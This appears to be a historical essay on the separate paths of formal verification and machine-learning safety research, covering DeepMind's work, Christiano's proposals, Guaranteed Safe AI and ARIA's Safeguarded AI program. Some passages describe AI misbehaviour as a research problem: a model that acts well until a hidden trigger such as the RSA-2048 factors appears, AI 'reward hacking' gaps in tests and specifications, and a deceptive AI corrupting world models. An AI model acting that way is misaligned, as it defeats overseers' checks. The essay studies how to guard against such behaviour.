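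The statement describes three lines of work: testing whether a system meets its specification, training it to do so, and proving that it does. The group tested reinforcement learning agents by searching for situations in which they fail. In one method, a second learned program predicts from past experience which situations are most dangerous, so the group can test those first. This method found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. One agent navigated mazes as well as people on average, but it failed completely in some very simple mazes and kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls.

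To prove that a specification held, the group used duality, as Wong and Kolter had, to put an upper bound on the largest possible violation. If the bound is low enough, no violation exists. The method is sound but incomplete. Kohli and colleagues cite Reluplex but neither of the 2016 agendas.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, explained its approach in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. The group followed whole regions of inputs through a network, as in abstract interpretation. Kohli thought this was in one way easier to do with neural networks than with ordinary software, because a network repeats a few simple operations while an ordinary program uses many different ones.

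DeepMind also had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle any intellectual task. Kohli called this team and his own "sister teams" that shared techniques. His team worked on problems in current systems, while the AGI team worked on problems that more powerful future systems might cause.

*Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means making a system's goals match what people want. Robustness means keeping the system safe when conditions change, when someone tampers with its inputs, or when it explores. Assurance means monitoring and controlling the system while it runs. DARPA used "assurance" more broadly, to include the proofs and tests that engineers carry out beforehand.

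Ortega and colleagues distinguish between the ideal specification (what people really want), the design specification (what engineers actually build in, such as a reward function) and the revealed specification (the goal that best describes what the system does). Learning from comparisons is meant to narrow the gap between people's wishes and the design. Certified training and verification can narrow the gap between design and behavior, which most of the work in the March 2019 statement concerns. That work falls under robustness. The group lists "learning specifications" as a future direction, since correct behavior is often hard to state precisely. It hoped to start from partial specifications and learn the rest from people's feedback. The statement thanks Maini, and also Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 comparisons paper.

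Kohli considered specification the more important problem. When asked whether machine learning systems could be formally verified, Kohli answered that "you can only verify what you can specify". If a network is supposed to do arithmetic, researchers can write the requirement as an equation and check the network against it, but they have no equation for "cat". A set of labeled pictures is only a partial specification, because it doesn't define what the network should do with any other picture.

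Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that most research on adversarial examples had dealt with small changes to images, as had their own results on certified training. They had only begun to explore specifications with more practical importance. In the interview, Kohli said that engineers need only a limited language to state requirements for a system with a narrow purpose. Kohli did not know what language would work for an AGI that could take on any problem. Human language was one candidate, but people would first have to find out whether the system understood the concepts in that language as they do.

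## What were the objections to verification, and the replies?

In an essay of February 2018, Paul Christiano, who had worked on "Concrete Problems" and on learning from comparisons, made much the same point as Kohli. Christiano asked how to stop a powerful AI system from ever failing catastrophically, even in situations its training did not cover. Good average performance is not enough if a single failure can do irreversible damage. The essay was mainly about "malign" failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and less about ordinary mistakes.

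Searching for failures and training on them only addresses the failures that developers find. Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 40th about 35,000 years, so failures that the developers never found will occur in the real world. A proof would cover every input. Christiano cited Reluplex and the certified defenses that Steinhardt had worked on, and named two problems with verification.

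One objection was that large networks are too complex to verify easily. Christiano thought this might be manageable if developers train the network to be easy to verify and prove only an undemanding property. The other objection was that nobody can write down a formula for "catastrophic". This specification problem at first seemed like "an unfixable deal-breaker", but Christiano offered three ways around it.

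### Verifying without a written specification

The first idea is to use a model of the overseer, the person or system that judges the AI's behavior. Let M(x) be the AI's output for input x, and let C(x, y) be 1 if the overseer would call output y catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is then

C(x, M(x)) = 0 for every x.

This approach doesn't require anyone to define a catastrophe, but developers must build C, the model of the overseer, and have good reason to trust it. Christiano admitted that this only moves the problem to C. The problem does become somewhat easier, because developers don't need C once the AI is in use, so C can be very slow. If a reliable model takes an hour to judge what the AI does in a second, a proof would give the fast AI the reliability of the slow model.

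Amplification creates a better overseer by letting a person hand parts of a hard question to many AI assistants, so the person can judge more than they could alone. If developers have a trusted model of one worker in such a team, they can combine many copies of it into a trusted model of the whole team. They verify a new AI against that team, build a stronger team out of the new AI, and repeat. Developers still need a trusted model of the first worker. For this, Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, with weaker AI systems, or with a simple explicit set of reasoning rules in place of a person.

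Christiano's third suggestion needs no explicit specification. It involves an adversary who looks for an input on which the AI behaves badly. Verifiers cannot list every input to show directly that no such input exists, so they get a shorter proof by imagining an adversary with more freedom than a real one. For the two-ReLU network, interval bounds let the adversary set a and b to 1 at the same time, although no input does this. Even that adversary cannot push y above 2, which proves in one step that no real input can.

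Christiano proposed keeping the imaginary adversary but replacing the formula for a bad output with a judge, such as a trained model, that can also assess the imaginary situations. If a capable adversary then found no catastrophe, this would be evidence of safety with what Christiano called "a subtle statistical interpretation", but it would not be a traditional certificate.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by a researcher whom Christiano advised at OpenAI, develops this idea. An AI might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An adversary could not produce that input during training, but could describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge who can see inside the AI might then work out what the AI would do on such an input.

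The same essay considers an AI that fails at random with some small probability. Suppose it has behaved well in n training steps, every step carries the same independent risk, and all levels of risk seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million good steps, the risk is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps and about 50% over the next million. A widely used system would soon take more steps in deployment than it took in training.

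Christiano considered none of the three ideas satisfactory on its own. The first two also make the complexity problem worse, because the verifier has to reason about the judge as well as the AI. The judge and the AI would probably both be large language models, which nobody has yet verified as a whole.

### The cost of asking the overseer

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, doubted that this was practical. Most verifiers are designed to consult the specification quickly and as often as needed, but here each consultation means running an overseer that uses a lot of resources. The developers would also have to infer the overseer's judgment on all possible inputs from a limited number of answers.

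Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the AI, verification should also take only somewhat more. Shah conceded that he had been imagining a very fast AI, but he still had doubts, because a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and the gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano thought this depended on the property being verified, and that verification might add little compute if avoiding catastrophe is easy and the task takes up nearly all of the network's capacity. Shah agreed that the extra compute was not always an obstacle.

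Certified training is the closest thing to a test of this so far, and its results favor Shah's view. Networks trained to provably keep the same answer when an image changes slightly lose much of their accuracy on ordinary images, even though the property sounds easy and a network that ignores its input has it automatically. "Never do anything catastrophic" may be easier to achieve, but nobody can measure that without a specification or a trusted judge.

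### Safety limits for the whole system

Verification researchers had a different answer to the specification problem. They proposed to specify limits on what the whole system may do and leave its intelligence unspecified. This is the end-to-end approach of the Berkeley proposal.

A simple guard program works well for a braking car. Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s, can slow down by 5 m/s every second, and takes half a second to react. It covers 10 m before the brakes engage and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking. A guard that brakes whenever a stationary object is 55 m away will therefore stop the car with 5 m to spare, and nobody has to define good driving to write it. The guard needs accurate distances and a dry road. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 m/s every second, the car would need 110 m to stop.

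The method succeeds here because the harm can be defined as a distance, engineers can use physics to predict the next few seconds, and stopping is usually safe. A general assistant that gives medical advice, answers email and writes software has none of these advantages. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so a verifier would need a very detailed model of both. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

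Engineers can still specify some limits on an assistant. They could prove, for example, that the software around it never lets it open files outside one folder, much as seL4 confined the attackers in the HACMS tests. But the assistant may still do harm through the files it is allowed to open and the people it is allowed to contact.

A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) explains why this gap is hard to close. Programmers can prove that their own software does what they want even under attack. To prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe every way the rest of the world can go wrong, unless the software affected nothing, which would make it safe but useless. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's old database server that no specification covers.

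Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal with Dalrymple, largely accepts this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the danger from AI lies in areas like these.

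### How much a proof is worth

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favored mathematical approaches to AI safety, had warned against expecting too much from proofs. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break a certain encryption system could also factor large numbers, which was believed to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, a kind of attack that Rabin's definition of security had left out. In another case, a "provably secure" signature scheme turned out to be easy to break because its four-page proof contained an error.

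MIRI expected the same two risks with artificial general intelligence. The definition of "friendly" might leave out something important, and the proof might be wrong. MIRI thought friendliness would be much harder to define than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy. Its message was "If we prove it correct, it might work", while a system without a proof definitely would not. MIRI offered little support for the second claim, which is much stronger than the first.

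Computer-checked proofs greatly reduce the risk of a faulty proof. In a 2005 comment that MIRI reprints, its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that this would matter for an AI that rewrites itself because, if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, so errors would not build up from one step to the next. Still, MIRI did not expect anyone to have to verify an entire AI. One possibility it mentioned was to design only the top layer of control so that people could prove things about it.

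### A proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, brought together 17 researchers from several of these lines of work. They included Seshia, Barrett and Wing, two of the people behind the 2015 research priorities (Russell and Tegmark), and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The proposal has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
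- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces checkable evidence that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model corresponds to E in the Berkeley proposal, and the specification to Φ. But the world model covers more than E, because it has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a correct limit with more computation.

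Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognize human concepts | Everything that people might want in any situation |
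| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The intermediate specification in the table could help with the chatbot, since a network could learn what people mean by "harm", but the proof would then depend on what the network had learned. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of harm that works in ordinary situations may fail once a capable AI optimizes for it. They reply that most other approaches to safety also need some formal goal, and that AI could help write better ones. This is true, but a proof makes the problem worse in one respect, because people may trust a wrong specification more once somebody has proved that the AI meets it.

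They give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Even a very good model therefore supports only short guarantees unless something corrects it along the way.

### Objections to the world model

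Dickson's main criticism is that a proof applies to a model, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

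The most disputed example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that such a proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, called the demand for such a proof a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

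Ammann replied that a verifier does not need an exact prediction. It could model a tiny patch of a human cell's surface and check whether any protein from the virus can help it enter the cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes are acceptable in a safety check. This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it does not cover all of Dickson's cases, because somebody could also insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. Ammann agrees that the full scheme is beyond current technology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something more modest, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

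In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected more broadly that the 2024 proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that the proposal's supporters spend that time studying specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that every approach relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That does not mean people could understand or check those models, as the higher levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' own scale require.

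Hatfield-Dodds also thinks networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. This matters less if the verifier checks each output, such as a program or a plan for a power grid, instead of the network that produced it. The black-box version of Simplex works this way, and Ammann points out that it only has to verify the next few steps. This also addresses much of the worry about short guarantees, but only where a safe backup exists.

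Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, or to the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work, but they add equipment that people also have to trust or verify.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, overstated what can be proved when he claimed, in the discussion of Dickson's essay, that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property a system really has. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every interpretation of the axioms. Some programs never crash even though this can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Omohundro's more practical point still holds, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify and don't have to prove things about arbitrary ones.

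In the same discussion, Omohundro described the aim as protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. One commenter went further and said the approach "isn't about AI at all", but about systems whose extremely capable programmers happen to be AIs. Another replied that a hostile AI could build infrastructure of its own. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a supporter of formal methods, also rejects the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving an AI "correct". On these accounts, verification limits the damage an unreliable AI can do but does not solve Christiano's problem.

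### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, made the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids while a "gatekeeper" let through only outputs with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods to produce these guarantees.

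The plan changed within two years. ARIA canceled a phase that would have trained specialized AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon be able to do the job anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this phase to the tools themselves. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

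Ammann took over as director. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to help large numbers of AI agents write verified software and, eventually, control systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as evidence that such systems work. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

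By December 2026 the program had produced more groundwork than guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes an open-source toolkit still in development and eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In the application it describes in most detail, a team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the process, and began working with companies on AI tools. The program runs until the end of 2027, so these results are not final. ARIA attributed its changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of specification. Still, the program has moved toward the kinds of problems on which formal methods had already succeeded, as its critics would have advised.

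### When AI agents write the proofs

The time needed to produce proofs has meanwhile fallen sharply, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents running its model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the project, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean. The seL4 team had needed about 20 person-years for a proof of 200,000 lines. Lines of proof are a crude measure, and proofs about software raise different difficulties, but the difference in speed is still very large.

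The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem said Claude's formalization reveals nothing new about mathematics and everything about what formalization can now do. Claude's agents had Andrew Wiles's proof to follow and a precise statement to prove. Lean would have accepted a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem, so Anthropic had a program compare the agents' statement with the one in Lean's standard library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the two matched. The same check isn't possible for a claim like "this assistant does no harm", because no library has a standard statement of it.

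Suppose an AI agent has to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is easy, but the program is useless. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because the program must be correct in every case. The checker stops the AI from exploiting gaps in the tests, but the AI can still exploit gaps in the specification, as the empty-list program does.

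Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with ordinary software, including software that AI writes. It helps less with trained networks, because many properties people want to prove about them are false, and some true ones may have no proof of manageable length. Dickson had expected AI to be useful for proving theorems but much less useful for modeling the world and writing specifications. In a thesis for ARIA, Ammann comes close to agreeing about where the difficulty now lies, writing that as proofs get larger, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them.

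ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people write and check specifications, for example by having an AI look for surprising cases that a draft would allow. Ammann does not want AI to write the world models by itself, since a mistaken or deceptive AI could build its errors into the standard people use to judge its work. People would have to review every model and specification, and they work much more slowly than the agents that write the proofs.

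## Did the two programs compete, and why did they stay apart?

There is no known case of either group losing a grant, a post or public attention to the other. The two groups seldom cited each other and got most of their money from different funders, but the reasons they stayed apart are harder to establish.

### Citations

Nobody appears to have measured how often the two groups cited each other from 2016 to 2019. The closest study is *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which counted papers up to 2019 on topics such as reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. It left out verifiability because its database searches could not isolate the relevant papers. Engineers use "verification" for many kinds of checking, so a search for the word probably returns many unrelated papers.

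*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of science that groups papers by citations. One cluster of 781 papers was mostly about testing and verifying machine learning systems. "Concrete Problems" was in a different cluster of 1,268 papers, many of them on the risks and future of AI. It was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

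The gap may be less wide than it looks, because the map also separates "Concrete Problems" from other technical work on safety. Adversarial examples had their own cluster of 4,406 papers, and research on learning goals from people fell into three clusters that belong largely to robotics. The map also includes papers from outside 2016–2019. Toner and Acharya did not use "verification" as a search term, so they may have missed other clusters on the subject.

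Other surveys give verification a small place in AI safety or none. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023. About 10% presented algorithms with analytical proofs, often without experiments. This category is broader than formal methods because it includes statistical error bounds. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of the clusters was about verification.

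Reference lists are a rough but more direct check. The 2017 version of the Berkeley proposal cites 74 works. Judging by their titles, three are about AI safety in general: "Concrete Problems", the 2015 open letter, and an article on concerns about AI by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. Another five are about inputs that fool neural networks. Thirty of the 74 have at least one of the proposal's three authors as an author, so Seshia and colleagues cited their own work far more often than work on machine learning safety.

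Amodei and colleagues praised the verification of aircraft and traffic control systems. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University had worked on verifying both kinds of system. When machine learning researchers later began proving properties of networks, the main papers cited verification tools such as Reluplex but neither of the 2016 programs.

### Funding

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded its first AI safety grants in 2015, before either program existed. The money came from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million for 37 researchers, while its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of $7.1 million. Applicants had asked for $105 million, so FLI funded only about 7% of the amount requested.

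Verification researchers were among those who won grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI listed verification first among its example research topics in computer science, and three of the 37 projects had "verification" or "verifying" in their titles. The largest of the three was Platzer's, on verifying cyber-physical systems that use AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, gives the recommended amount as $200,000, close to the average grant. *Research Projects of André Platzer* confirms that FLI supported the work.

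Dario Amodei, a lead author on "Concrete Problems," helped run a grant program that paid for formal verification. He sat on the panel that reviewed the proposals, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of them received grants. Open Philanthropy does not name these proposals, so there is no way to tell whether Platzer's was among them.

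DARPA budgeted $33.2 million for the first two years of Assured Autonomy, almost five times the FLI total, and HRL's contract alone was worth more than all 37 FLI grants combined. Many FLI projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A verification group with access to DARPA money had little reason to compete for grants of that size. The Berkeley researchers' 2017 paper acknowledges four grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a military fellowship and a research center partly sponsored by DARPA, but no funding from FLI or Open Philanthropy.

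People concerned with long-term AI safety may have helped bring government money into the field. An NSF program director contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy suspected that a DARPA program on explainable AI was related to interest in the FLI grants, but had no specific evidence.

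One hint of possible tension is that by 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about researchers who describe their project as AI safety but do the work they would have done anyway. A formal methods researcher who applied for safety money could easily attract this suspicion, but so could someone from any other established field, and Open Philanthropy did not single out verification.

If either program lost attention to another topic, it was probably adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of that topic may have led researchers to neglect related problems. But the three clusters on robustness, including the one on verification, had almost no papers before 2014 and grew rapidly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya also estimate that safety research may have made up less than 1% of all AI research, so both programs could grow without taking researchers from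 each other.

### Meetings

The two groups did meet. In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt used FLI money for a workshop on reliable machine learning at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. At the 2017 workshop in the series, the Berkeley group presented a method for testing the neural networks in self-driving cars. Larger joint meetings followed.

| Date | Meeting | Organizers or host |
|---|---|---|
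| August–September 2017 | Machine Learning and Formal Methods, Dagstuhl, Germany | Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause, Sanjit Seshia, Xiaojin Zhu |
| March 2018 | Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces, Dagstuhl | Nils Jansen, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Pushmeet Kohli, Jan Křetínský |
| July 2018 | Summit on Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods, Oxford | Federated Logic Conference |
| March 2019 | Verification of Neural Networks, Stanford | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
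| May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, New Orleans | Researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere, at the conference ICLR |
| Autumn 2019 | Trustworthy AI, New York | Columbia University's Data Science Institute |

Wing, who directed the Columbia institute, writes that its symposium brought together researchers from formal methods, security and privacy, fairness, and machine learning. (Wing's article gives the year as 2020 but is itself dated February 2020, so the symposium must have taken place in 2019.)

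Seshia and Kohli each organized one of the Dagstuhl seminars, and both already combined the two fields in their research. No one who wrote "Concrete Problems" organized either seminar, but Krause works on safe exploration, one of the paper's five problems. The New Orleans workshop was subtitled "Specification, Robustness and Assurance", the three headings DeepMind's safety team had used in 2018.

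Stanford also set up a permanent Center for AI Safety, which is led by Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the developers of Reluplex. Dorsa Sadigh, who had co-written the Berkeley proposal before moving to Stanford, also joined. Here, verification researchers adopted the name "AI safety" for a program that included machine learning.

The groups therefore had plenty of chances to learn about each other's work, so they probably did not stay apart simply because they had never met.

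### Different systems

Verification researchers mostly studied cars and aircraft, while many machine learning safety researchers were interested in agents that might one day do almost any task. A car's dangers are easier to specify than a general agent's, which is consistent with DARPA's choice of vehicles for its Assured Autonomy program.

The systems the two programs studied often differed less than their ambitions did. Amodei and colleagues used a cleaning robot and a quadcopter as examples, and OpenAI's Safety Gym consists of simulated robots that avoid physical hazards. Verification researchers would have found these systems familiar.

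The explanation works well for certified training, where both groups were interested in image classifiers and could test their methods on the same handwritten digits and small photographs. It works less well for learning from comparisons. The Berkeley group studied simulated driving and Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, yet both arrived at nearly the same method. The explanation also doesn't account for why the Safety Gym researchers tested no shields, since the research on shields also dealt with agents learning in small simulated worlds.

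### Different time horizons

The two groups may also have stayed apart because one was working on present systems and the other on future ones. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety through the part of the foundation devoted to global catastrophic risks, while DARPA wanted tools for vehicles it could test within a few years. The citation map also fits this explanation, since it puts "Concrete Problems" in the same cluster as books about superintelligence.

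But the machine learning program deliberately focused on problems researchers could study in 2016, and Amodei had said it was too early to work directly on superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest group of papers in their review dealt with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary problem for present systems.

Some formal verification work also concerned the distant future, so the choice of method did not depend on the time horizon. One of FLI's verification grants went to a University of Cambridge project on AI systems that improve themselves. Russell and colleagues had noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it hard for such a system to prove that its successor is safe. The project planned to build toy agents that used proposed ways around this problem, partly to encourage others to develop better theorem-proving software for it.

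Different time horizons help explain why DeepMind had separate teams for current and future systems. But those teams shared techniques, so working on different horizons did not have to keep researchers apart.

### Proof or experiment

Some researchers openly disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Another FLI grant, for example, went to IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, which used its proposal to argue against proof. It gave three reasons:

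- Proofs rest on idealized assumptions that do not describe the real world accurately.
- An AI system that modifies itself only when it has a proof runs into a logical obstacle and gradually loses trust in its successors.
- Finding a useful change that can be proved beneficial takes extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search.

IDSIA proposed to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and test them against experience. The system would slowly adopt the changes that worked and drop the ones that failed. This is nearly the opposite of the Cambridge project's approach to the same problem. Even here, the disagreement did not stop FLI from funding both.

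Trial and error has a weakness if a single bad change can do serious damage or if a system behaves differently after testing.

Wing describes a less ideological difference. A traditional proof that a system M has a property P, written M ⊨ P, usually covers every possible input, but a learned model is only supposed to work on some kinds of data. Nobody expects a pedestrian detector to work on X-rays. Wing therefore proposes to write the problem as

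D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, including data the model has not yet encountered. For the pedestrian detector, D might be a probability distribution over street scenes. P would then have to hold for that distribution and perhaps for similar ones, but not for every distribution of images.

D is hard to write down, and verification risks being circular, because the people who verify the model may make the same mistaken assumptions about future data as the people who built it. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Verification would then depend partly on the kind of evidence that machine learning researchers already use.

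Wing also says that machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the "gold standard". This may help explain why certified training caught on with them. It produces a provable error rate, which researchers can compare on standard images just as they compare accuracy, so they could accept the method without changing how they judged papers.

The division between proof and experiment was never complete, though. Falsification, a large part of the Berkeley program, is a kind of experiment, and Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", later proved properties of networks. The division also does not explain why the two groups did not combine their work on learning from comparisons, since both relied on experiments there.

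### Different conferences and careers

The Berkeley proposal's reference list shows little overlap between the two groups' publications. Only two of its 74 entries are from the main program of ICML, both on inferring a person's goals from behavior. None is from NeurIPS, the other leading machine learning conference. Many of the rest come from conferences on verification, control and circuit design.

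Where researchers publish also affects who appears in later studies of the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. "Formal verification" was one of their 114 keywords for safety, but they included no verification conferences, so a researcher who published only at those would be missing from their network, however relevant the work was. Their figure measures a different divide, but it shows how strongly researchers can keep to their own group even when their interests overlap.

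Of the five explanations, this one accounts best for the people who crossed between the fields. Kohli came to DeepMind after working on machine learning, game theory and computer vision, and then led a team that had verification as one of its aims. Ramana Kumar, who led FLI's Cambridge project, had helped develop CakeML, a compiler with a computer-checked proof of correctness. By 2019 Kumar was at DeepMind, where he had co-written an article on one of the five concrete problems, designing agents that avoid side effects, according to a reading list from Wiblin and Harris. In each case, an employer that valued both kinds of work made it easier to cross.

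Separate conferences may have resulted from the division as well as caused it, because some of the older methods did not transfer to machine learning. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed about 300 papers and described a "missing connection" between machine learning research and established safety principles. It cites an analysis of car software which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models. The other 60% or so might apply, so technical differences explain only part of the separation.

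### Network size

In 2017 Reluplex could handle only networks far smaller than those used for image recognition, so a machine learning researcher could reasonably have concluded that verification had little to offer yet. Mohseni and colleagues point out that the difficulty also depends on the input, since small models that read a few sensors do not raise the same verification problems as models that process images.

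This limit applies to proofs about the network itself, not to falsification or Simplex. Machine learning safety researchers could have used both methods on their own agents, so network size cannot explain why they mostly did not use them.

The difficulty of verifying large networks helps explain why the early work on certified training used small ones. This difficulty mattered more after 2019, when much of machine learning safety turned to large language models.

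None of the five explanations covers every exception. The two fields came closest to merging in certified training. Unlike the other cases, it had a simple property that both groups accepted and a computer could check, namely robustness to small changes in an image. In learning from comparisons, the goal was unknown, so there was no such property to prove, and the two groups worked on the problem separately.
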